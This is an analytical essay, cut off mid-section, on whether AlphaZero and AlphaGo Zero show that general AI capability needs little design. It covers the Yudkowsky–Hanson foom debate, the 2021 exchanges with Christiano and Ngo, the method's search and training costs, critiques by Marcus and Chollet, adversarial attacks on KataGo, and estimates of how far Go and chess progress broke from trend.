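# AlphaZero's mastery of Go, chess and shogi as evidence that general capability comes cheap

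## The argument and the debate it came from

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made public in December 2017. DeepMind applied a single learning method separately to Go, chess and shogi (the Japanese relative of chess), and the program reached superhuman strength in all three. It started from the rules and learned through self-play, playing against itself and adjusting to the results. Two months earlier, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go, in the same way. AlphaGo Zero had replaced the AlphaGo of 2016, which began its training on records of human games.

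Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has treated these programs as evidence that capability across many domains takes less design than people expected, and that AI can therefore advance very fast. His fullest statement of the case predates AlphaZero and is an October 2017 post about AlphaGo Zero. His remarks on AlphaZero itself are scattered through chat logs from late 2021.

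"Cheap" can mean three things here, and the evidence for each is different. A capability may require little design, so that a method with few parts and few tricks, described in a few pages, is enough. It may require little human knowledge, so that nobody has to give the system what players or engineers worked out over centuries. Or it may require little computing or time. A program can require little of one of these and a great deal of another. "General" is ambiguous too. AlphaZero's method covered three games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each, and the chess network could not play Go.

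### The debate of 2008

The argument goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own capabilities very quickly. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to have a set of tools rapidly improve one another, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early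 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds should do better.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure largely to weak "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to that same competitor. He thought that human brains had recursivity and that Engelbart's team had too little of it.

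The underlying disagreement was about architecture, the general design of a mind as opposed to the knowledge stored in it. Yudkowsky recalled nine years later, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, that Hanson doubted architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each domain and special-purpose components, which many specialised firms would supply to one another in an AI economy. Yudkowsky argued that humans seemed to have an architectural improvement over chimpanzees that mattered a lot. Hanson answered that this was a one-time gain, which came from letting culture accumulate.

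### The post of October 2017

When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side of that exchange. His argument has four steps.

1. DeepMind threw out human knowledge of Go, and play improved. AlphaGo Zero made no use of the joseki (standard sequences of moves, mostly in the corners) or of the tactics that players had developed over centuries. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play and became the strongest version yet. On Yudkowsky's understanding of Hanson, this kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to be the bulwark against rapid gains in many domains at once.
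2. The design became simpler. The earlier AlphaGo had one network that proposed moves and another that judged positions, and both fed into Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead that samples promising lines of play. AlphaGo Zero had a single network (though it kept the search) and no features that engineers had crafted by hand.
3. One laboratory did it. In the economy Hanson expected, adapting AI to a domain takes components from all over the market, so no single group pulls far ahead. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was Google's own chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), or DeepMind's skill at using ideas that already existed, or both.
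4. Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years. Yudkowsky had rested most of his 2008 case on self-improvement. Here there was none, only people improving and simplifying an architecture, and the result already looked to him like foom.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go, unlike most of the world, is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He replied that Go still took humans centuries to learn. He argued that a defender of Hanson would now have to assume that the wider world holds many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days, and that such a machine could not quickly absorb what humans already know. He asked readers to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. This shifts the burden of proof more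 than it answers the objection. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator and every game has a clear winner, whereas a program arguing contract law against itself would have no comparable way to determine which side had won.

Yudkowsky said outright that humans do something more general that AlphaGo does not do. He argued that if progress is going to be slow, domain by domain and dependent on a large market even after AI acquires whatever makes humans general, then progress without that ingredient should not look like AlphaGo Zero. He did not claim a successful forecast. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of these gains, because reality turned out to be more extreme than his own position.

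The discarded joseki are evidence about how much human knowledge a capability needs, the merged networks about how much design it needs, and the two years about how much time. The amount of computing doesn't fit the argument well. Yudkowsky mentioned that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs, but that is what the finished program uses to play. Training took far more, and he himself conceded that Google's chips might be why nobody else could repeat the work.

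### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an AI economy could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system's abilities could outgrow those of the whole rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science, he noted, already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which beats human prediction in many fields. Together, these tools had not come close to human-level AI. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more. He accepted that architecture can matter a lot within a single tool, but argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where the many details matter more than the architecture. One capable system that mainly uses one simple tool is therefore weak evidence about how complex a broad system must be. Hanson wanted to judge that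 from the complexity of the strongest existing broad systems, including the human brain.

In a separate post on the Go programs, Hanson put this in terms of innovation. He argued that gains are often lumpy for a single product but much smoother for a nation, because a nation combines the work of many teams. A Go program has the scope of a product, so a sudden leap in Go is not unusual. An AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have something like the scope of a nation. He invited his critics to collect data on software projects and find a class of AI programs with unusual generality and unusually lumpy gains.

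Hanson has the stronger argument about the single case, because one program for one game cannot settle how many parts a broad intelligence needs. But he answered the point about design and said little about the discarded human knowledge, which counted more directly against the view Yudkowsky attributed to him. His argument was also vulnerable to the kind of evidence AlphaZero supplied two months later, when much the same tool, no more complicated than before, mastered chess and shogi too. Three board games are a tiny part of an economy, so this evidence justifies only a small change in view. A long run of systems, each broader than the last and none more complicated, would justify a larger one.

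### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

By 2021 there were newer systems to argue over, including DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which searched using a model of the game it had learned instead of the rules, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. That year MIRI published logs in which Yudkowsky debated the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, among others.

At a question session in early September, Yudkowsky said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity was needed to start producing systems that generalise, and how fast they improve with more computing power. He listed AlphaZero and MuZero among the systems that scale this way and GPT-3 as one that does not. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, to look more like MuZero. When his debate with Ngo opened on 5 September, Yudkowsky explained that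 an operator could run MuZero at a greater search depth, while GPT-3 had no comparable setting to increase.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against Hanson that day was GPT-3, though, rather than any of the game-playing systems. Hanson had expected developers to train systems on many specific domains, with little of what they learned in one carrying over to another. Yudkowsky's old counterexample was that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. In 2008 he had argued that a complex architecture should generalise further than Hanson expected. GPT-3, he said, had a simpler architecture and generalised even further than that.

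Yudkowsky mentions AlphaZero most directly in another conversation with Ngo later that month. Ngo asked whether he had been moved by Christiano's arguments that AI would make substantial progress before any self-improving takeoff. Yudkowsky did not remember being moved by them, but he "sure shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero" and the deep learning revolution as a whole. In 2008 he had defended fast progress by way of self-improvement, because that was his most powerful answer to Hanson. He said he had missed a more boring way for Hanson's objections to fail, which was that somebody could throw 10,000 TPUs at a problem and make progress. He considered this an example of what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which holds that things tend to go wrong at some dull point well before the interesting one. Progress of this kind takes little design work but a lot of expensive hardware.

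On 14 September Yudkowsky commented line by line on an essay by Christiano, and the two then argued about it. They come closest to the question of generality in the log of that exchange. Yudkowsky credited MuZero and GPT-3 with "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but that MuZero outdid chimpanzees at a wide variety of Atari games and GPT-3 at a wide variety of text problems. He attributed their breadth to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors, which can memorise a huge number of shallow patterns. He cited AlphaGo for a different purpose, as a program that broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI technology. He declared that Hanson's hopes of domain specificity, and of smooth progress in things like Go, "now stand refuted". Christiano thought Yudkowsky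 was significantly overestimating the break, and attributed such jumps to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had determined the pace of progress.

"Refuted" is too strong. GPT-3 was real evidence against the expectation that each domain needs its own training, and stronger evidence than any board game could provide. But Hanson's 2017 reply was about systems as broad as an economy, and Yudkowsky himself described the systems of 2021 as shallower than a chimpanzee.

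The two sides also disagreed about whether game-playing systems were the right evidence to use in judging progress toward AGI. In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from far fewer frames of play. Yudkowsky considered this line of work the central contemporary model for approaching AGI. Christiano thought a fourfold gain in a year was not very surprising on a benchmark with tiny economic relevance and few people working on it.

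### Ngo's opposite reading

Ngo drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same programs. In a write-up of 25 September 2021, he observed that systems far less general than people had thought necessary had met one "grand challenge" after another. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but it was mastered by an algorithm that is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning, but the programs that mastered it were nowhere near generalising to anything else, and he said the same of the systems for StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected the pattern to hold until after AI had become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

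Ngo's view differs from Yudkowsky's 2017 post in large part because the two men are describing different things. Ngo is describing the trained player, which can only play Go, while Yudkowsky is describing the method, which DeepMind could apply to another game with little change. Both descriptions are correct, but only Yudkowsky's gives some support to the idea that generality is easy to achieve, and only for generality of method.

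Yudkowsky accepted more of Ngo's forecast than Ngo had expected. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before the world ends. He did not extend this to designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make, which he called a different order of problem.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what lies between shallow and deep. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, since anyone who memorises enough patterns has to start understanding them abstractly. Yudkowsky agreed with the last point but did not think it followed that architectures like GPT's would reach general intelligence. Ngo also argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees could be explained without a major change of algorithm. Humans have bigger brains, some small adaptations that make them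 better at learning from one another, and a rich culture to grow up in. AI systems train on human culture from the start, so he did not expect them to get a large boost from it later. Hanson had made a similar argument in 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture of what was missing but would not publish it, because a correct list would help people build AGI. His refusal is consistent with his fears, but it means outsiders cannot check his claim.

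### From simple design to fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay ordinary until a sudden end.

Even if general capability takes little design, a fast takeoff does not follow without further premises, and Yudkowsky noticed part of this difficulty himself. In the same answer where he described his unpleasant surprise, he added a "flip side": if plain scaling can carry a system to human level or somewhat past it without self-improvement, it becomes more plausible that the world spends a while short of superintelligence before any foom begins. His reasoning was presumably that in the 2008 picture, a system reached high capability through a feedback loop, so it was already in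 the loop when it got there. If people can reach the same level by buying chips, progress can pause until they buy more. He was not sure that this helps anything, and in the conversation of 5 September he still put the interval between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world at less than five years.

The speed of the Go programs is also less clear evidence of rapid progress than it seemed in 2017. Yudkowsky had long held that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI should cross it quickly. In a later conversation with Ngo, he said he now thought that interval was a little broader, because the Alpha programs took a couple of years to get from professional strength to world-beating even once they had an algorithm that scaled. Four years earlier, he had cited roughly the same stretch of history as an example of something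 that looks like foom. He added that the crossing seemed to be getting shorter over time, with Go taking less time than chess.

Simplicity also complicates the third step of the 2017 argument, the one about a single laboratory. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and narrows when information leaks. A simple design does both, because a small team can find it and a rival who hears of it has little else to learn. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his own 2021 forecast, which was that in the best case only a very few groups would have AGI for three months to two years before too many others had it too.

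## The AlphaZero experiment, and what was built into it

DeepMind described AlphaZero in two papers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 preprint, set out the method and some first results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in 2018, kept the method, reported more thorough tests and changed some of the training figures. Claims about how fast AlphaZero learned Go depend heavily on which paper they come from.

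### How the program learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move, plus a number $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move the program runs a batch of simulations, 800 of them during training. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree. The rule for choosing moves along the way comes from AlphaGo Zero, whose search AlphaZero took over almost unchanged. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, define it, the simulation takes the move $a$ in position $s$ with the largest value of

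$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. The constant $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on $Q$. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that value in the average of every move on the path.

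In an example with made-up numbers, a position has three legal moves, $c$ is 1, and 16 simulations are already done, so the square root is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 × 4/2 = 0.20 | −0.10 |

The next simulation goes through B, even though the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose it ends in a position worth −0.40 to the player choosing the move. B's count rises to 6 and its average drops to (5 × 0.20 − 0.40)/6 = 0.10. Its total is now about 0.28, below A's 0.32, so the following simulation goes through A.

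Once all 800 simulations are done, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$. If the visits split 300, 460 and 40, then $\boldsymbol\pi$ is 0.375, 0.575 and 0.05, and B has overtaken A. During training the program draws its move at random in these proportions, plays both sides to the end, and records the result $z$ as +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

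$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities $\mathbf p$ that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large parameters. If the network had forecast 0.10 in the example and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.81. The second would be about 1.00, and would fall to 0.84 if the network matched the search exactly. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network a better target, and nothing in this loop is specific to chess.

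### Results and cost

In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer championship. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games at one minute a move, drew 72 and lost none. For the *Science* paper, they gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program, and 91.2% in the later match. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 and later won 61% of games, though its opponent was a version with comparable training, not the stronger one DeepMind had trained for 40 days.

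For each game, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 64 (according to the preprint) or 16 (according to *Science*) second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. Training took 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi. For Go it took 34 hours according to the preprint and 13 days according to *Science*. The well-known figure of four hours for chess is how long AlphaZero trained before it first outplayed Stockfish. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about 5 years to play the chess training games and, based on the *Science* figures, about 178 years to play the Go games.

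Training AlphaGo Zero also took far more hardware than the four TPUs in Yudkowsky's post. Silver and colleagues used 64 graphics processors and 19 servers just to update the network. Self-play required additional hardware to produce 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At roughly 200 moves a game, that adds up to about 12 years of search time, so about 1,500 searches must have been running at any moment.

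Later work reduced the computing needed, largely by adding human design. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in AlphaZero's style, adds prediction targets, changes to the network and some hand-engineered input features. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) credits these changes with improving efficiency by several orders of magnitude over earlier programs. KataGo overtook two strong open-source rivals after 513 GPU-days of training. So two senses of "cheap", needing little design and needing little computing, trade off against each other here. AlphaZero needed little design partly because DeepMind could afford so much computing.

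### What carried over from game to game

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method, search, network design | shared | shared | shared |
| Settings | shared, except exploration noise and learning-rate schedule | same | same |
| Trained network | its own | its own | its own |
| Board encoding | 119 layers of 8 × 8 | 362 layers of 9 × 9 | 17 layers of 19 × 19 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

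The layers record where each kind of piece is in the current position and where it was in the previous seven, along with details such as castling rights. Somebody who knew the rules had to write these encodings, but performance did not depend much on their exact form. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured move encoding for chess and shogi with a flat list, training slowed slightly and the final strength was almost identical.

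The network design transferred to chess and shogi better than one might have expected. It applies the same pattern detectors at every point of the board, which suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points. It seems less suited to chess, where a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games, and describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

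That generality covers games with a good deal in common, and the algorithm relies on every one of the shared features:

- The rules are exact and a computer can apply them. Each simulation needs to know precisely what position follows from a move.
- Both players see everything, so the search never has to guess at hidden cards or plans.
- There are two players with opposed interests. One network can serve both sides, and a copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength.
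- Every game ends in a clear result, which supplies $z$ without a human judge.
- Practice is free and unlimited. In the preprint's runs AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, and losing cost it nothing.

Zvi Mowshowitz drew up much of this list in October 2017, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that Go is bounded and deterministic, gives the players complete information, and has a well-defined victory condition with no intermediate goals. He thought the method should work on chess "with almost no modifications", and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it. He was less sure about poker, where a program that trains against itself might be vulnerable to strategies it had learned not to use.

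Another commenter, gjm, doubted the chess prediction. Counting material is quick in chess and gives a program much of the information it needs, so he expected a slow, sophisticated network to lose to a fast conventional searcher on equal hardware. When the preprint appeared, he estimated that AlphaZero had used some 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power. He roughly reckoned that Stockfish, with that much extra hardware, would score about 80% against its ordinary self, whereas AlphaZero had scored 64%. In the *Science* paper, AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, but that makes up only a factor of ten in a gap that gjm put at thousands. His figures were guesses, and Stockfish could not have run on TPUs anyway, but the chess match is still much better evidence about design than about computing.

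Mowshowitz correctly predicted the extension to chess by checking a list of properties, without assuming that the method would work more widely. Gjm's doubts show that the result wasn't obvious beforehand, so it deserves some weight, but mostly as evidence about other games with those properties.

### How blank the slate was

In *AlphaZero*, the announcement of the final results on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called the program "a single system" that had taught itself all three games. This is true only of the method, which produced a separate player for each game. DeepMind did not show that learning chess helped with shogi, as it might help a person. The announcement also acknowledged that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified tasks and presented AlphaZero as a step towards overcoming this problem, which is hard to accept for trained players that were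 each confined to one game.

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that the programs had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats any mind's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three, but DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the repeated pattern detectors, the structure of the board and the rules. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program had started with far less. It received the screen's pixels, the score and the joystick's moves, but had no rules or search. He suspected that it would have failed at Go, and concluded that the Go programs owed part of their strength to the extra structure.

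DeepMind's measurements support his point about the search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. The same network playing without search scored 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Even without search during play, the network had learned from the moves that search selected during training.

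There is good evidence that human knowledge of Go itself was unnecessary. DeepMind trained a second copy of the AlphaGo Zero network on records of expert games. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaZero also dropped a Go-specific aid. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so AlphaGo Zero had used these symmetries to get eight training positions from each one it played. Marcus counted the decision to leave out this technique for chess as another use of human knowledge. But AlphaZero left it out for Go too, and still beat AlphaGo Zero.

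Marcus was right that a lot was built in, but most of it was the same for all three games, which is what the argument from simple design depends on. He and DeepMind also disagreed less about the method's scope than their rhetoric suggests. Marcus accepted that the mechanisms may well be enough for two-player games that are deterministic, discrete, fully visible and zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss). The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information". DeepMind later removed the given rules from the search in MuZero but kept the tree search itself.

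### Skill bought with practice

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that results like these measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He imagines a lookup table that stores a good action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game without getting any better at anything else. Chollet would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks its developers did not anticipate, given what it started with and how much experience it needed.

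AlphaZero does badly by that standard. A person playing two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000, so AlphaZero's chess training amounted to a thousand such lifetimes. Its developers also knew all three games in advance. Chollet added in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. A more practical objection is that someone worried about rapid progress has little reason to care how many games a machine needs if it can play them all in nine hours. This objection holds where practice is quick and safe. In medicine or engineering, where each trial takes time and a failure can do serious damage, a machine can't get a thousand lifetimes of practice, so Chollet's measure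 is the relevant one.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

Chollet expected systems trained this way to be brittle in situations they had not practised, and Go has since provided a test. Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. They were trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet won over 97% of games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. The most effective adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions a move.

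Human amateurs beat the adversaries at Go, yet the attack also works on other superhuman Go programs. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. They also cite a separate team whose adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations a move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, June 2024) tested three defences. None held against newly trained adversaries, although the better ones made attacks require more computation. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won 92% of games. The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and a new adversary beat the resulting program in 81% of games with under 5% of the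 defender's training computation. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and ring attacks beat that too.

The transformer result largely rules out the network design as the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits may never see the positions that would expose a mistake they both make. If they are right, the weakness is evidence against the claim that self-play makes human knowledge unnecessary. The programs rediscovered centuries of Go theory and went beyond it, but they missed something about ring-shaped groups that amateurs learn easily.

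## Whether progress in games and later benchmarks broke from trend

KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is evidence against the quality of the Go programs, but it doesn't change how early they arrived. Their timing matters because it suggests how much warning people might have of powerful AI. If capabilities rise steadily, people can extrapolate the trend and prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. Before a sudden takeoff, the conventional view is still that powerful AI is thirty years away, and any safety work has to be ready in advance, without trial and error. A sharp break from trend in Go would be a small precedent for a sudden takeoff.

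Yudkowsky had treated the rise of the Go programs as such a break since 2017. In September 2021 Christiano checked it against the record.

### How early the Go programs were

Christiano made his estimate twice, in a chat log that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published later that year (Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress). He first used stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best programs of 2012 played at 4 or 5 dan, the level of a strong amateur. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo that beat the European champion was 4 or 5 stones stronger than those programs, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play. The gain was therefore close to the usual rate. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead, so he did not think that passing them was a big discontinuity.

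DeepMind's best system later gained about 8 more stones, a larger jump that put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. Christiano subtracted about 3 stones to account for computing power and concluded that the system was perhaps six years early, or five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the jump look predictable. He also found 8 stones hard to believe, since he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not give nine stones to Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, which DeepMind put at 230 points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's win.

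He then redid the estimate in Elo:

1. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year.
2. The new system stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 one, which is 3,200/200 = 16 years of progress.
3. It took about 5 years, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. Hardware used during play explained at least 2 of those years, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. That left 7 to 9.

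In a later edit he settled on about 10, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The 10 is a judgement, since it is higher than his own discounts leave. The yearly rate is soft too. At 230 points a year, a full stone, the same gap amounts to 14 years of progress and a lead of 9 before any discount. Nor could anyone measure a gap of 3,200 points directly. On the Elo scale a player who scores a share $s$ of the points leads by

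$$d = 400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

and a lead of 3,200 means that the weaker side would score about one point in 100 million games. Such a figure has to come from a chain of matches between programs closer in strength, and inflation in each link adds up. But even with harsh discounts the lead is several years. Yudkowsky was right that Go broke from its trend, and Christiano had doubled his first estimate by the end of the exchange.

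Christiano called the system AlphaZero, but the paper he linked is about AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go. His ten-year figure is therefore evidence about speed but not breadth.

### Invention or industry

Christiano attributed the jump to how little had been invested in playing Go well before DeepMind arrived. Even the first AlphaGo involved much more engineering effort than any earlier attempt. He expected important technologies to improve more predictably. An innovation usually starts small and has little impact, but more people work on it as it becomes valuable, and it then improves in many predictable steps, as an industry does. He thought deep learning was already well along that path. Computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and genome sequencing had all developed this way, and he asked Yudkowsky for any example besides nuclear weapons that had not.

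Yudkowsky's example was the Wright Flyer. He thought of AGI as a thing somebody builds, which then bypasses the world economy, whereas Christiano thought of it as an industry that contributes to the economy throughout its life. A week earlier, in a published conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky had attacked the assumption that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He gave Bitcoin as a counterexample, because a year before it appeared, no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas had carried a tenth of its transactions. He also pointed out that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find industries and measures that produce them.

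Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry in the meantime. The atomic bomb also fitted his view better than it first appears, because building it took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from coal, nuclear weapons or biology. Christiano accepted that as a position but complained that Yudkowsky offered no short-term prediction with it.

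He conceded that if AI improving AI went the way AlphaZero had gone, "it would happen extremely fast", but he considered such jumps rare, and rarer still in technologies that many people care about. He proposed asking how long each AI system would need to reach a runaway rise in capability, and guessed that this time would halve about every year. At that rate, a system needing two years would arrive about thirteen years before one needing two hours, so the slow rise would happen first and the fast one would never occur. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that the gap between the two had to exceed two years.

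The Go record therefore supports both men. It shows that a large laboratory can move a field ten years ahead, but few people were working on computer Go at the time. Christiano's account can be tested further, because it implies that AlphaZero's method should have gained less in games that people had already put more work into.

### Chess

By that standard chess is the hardest case, because more programmers had worked on it, and for longer. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish in the first match and about 57% in the longer one, leads of about 100 and 50 Elo. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress, which Christiano had used for his Go rate, put the long-run gain in chess at about 50 points a year. So AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of trend in chess, with a large advantage in hardware, compared with roughly ten years in Go. Shogi had fewer engine developers than chess, and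 AlphaZero's lead there was between its leads in chess and Go. It won about 91% of games against Elmo, which is a lead of roughly 400 points.

The order fits Christiano's explanation, but three games are a small sample, and they differ in more than how neglected they were. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which narrows the rating gaps at the top. The network design also suited Go best.

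Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had firm views about the chess curve at the time. Yudkowsky expected a small rise at Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, then a flatter stretch and a jump for DeepMind's programs. But he couldn't remember anyone remarking on a break in the trend. Christiano pointed to a yearly list of computer ratings but admitted that it ended too early to show what neural networks had contributed.

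Later events favour the view that when many teams compete, rivals adopt a sudden advance and catch up. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, won the main computer chess championship in 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type invented for shogi. It runs on an ordinary processor, and because one move changes only a few of its inputs, the program can update its evaluation quickly instead of recalculating it from scratch. Stockfish kept its fast search, which examines far more positions than AlphaZero's, and began winning again.

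A specialised engine regained the lead within about three years of AlphaZero's debut by adapting one general idea to chess. It also relied on the general method more directly, since its developers later trained its networks partly on data from Leela. This is discouraging for a laboratory hoping to hold a lead. It is a smaller setback for the claim that general methods need little design, because AlphaZero's simple approach was enough to overtake decades of chess engineering, though not to stay ahead once the engineers had learned from it.

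### The dispute over EfficientZero

The next test was EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned each Atari game from only about two hours of play. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky said that this, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", as Christiano and Yudkowsky record. Neglect of this line of research seemed to him a weak explanation for the result, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero and its predecessors.

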